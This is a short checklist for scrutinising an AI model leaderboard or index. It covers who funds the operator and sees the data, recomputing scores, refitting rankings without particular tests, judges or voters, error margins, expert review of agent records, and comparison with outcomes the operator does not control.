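- Find out who pays the operator, who supplies the tests or votes, and who sees the data.
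- Recompute several scores from the raw results, then predict results held back from the fit.
- Refit the ranking without each group of tests, each model judge and the most active voters, and note which positions change.
- Work out the margin of error on the difference between models, and check whether it allows for repeated tasks and voters.
- Have experts read a sample of winning answers, failed answers and full agent records.
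- Rebuild the index as it stood at earlier dates to see whether past jumps came from new models or new tests.
- Compare the ranking with an outcome that the operator doesn't control, such as accepted work or time saved.
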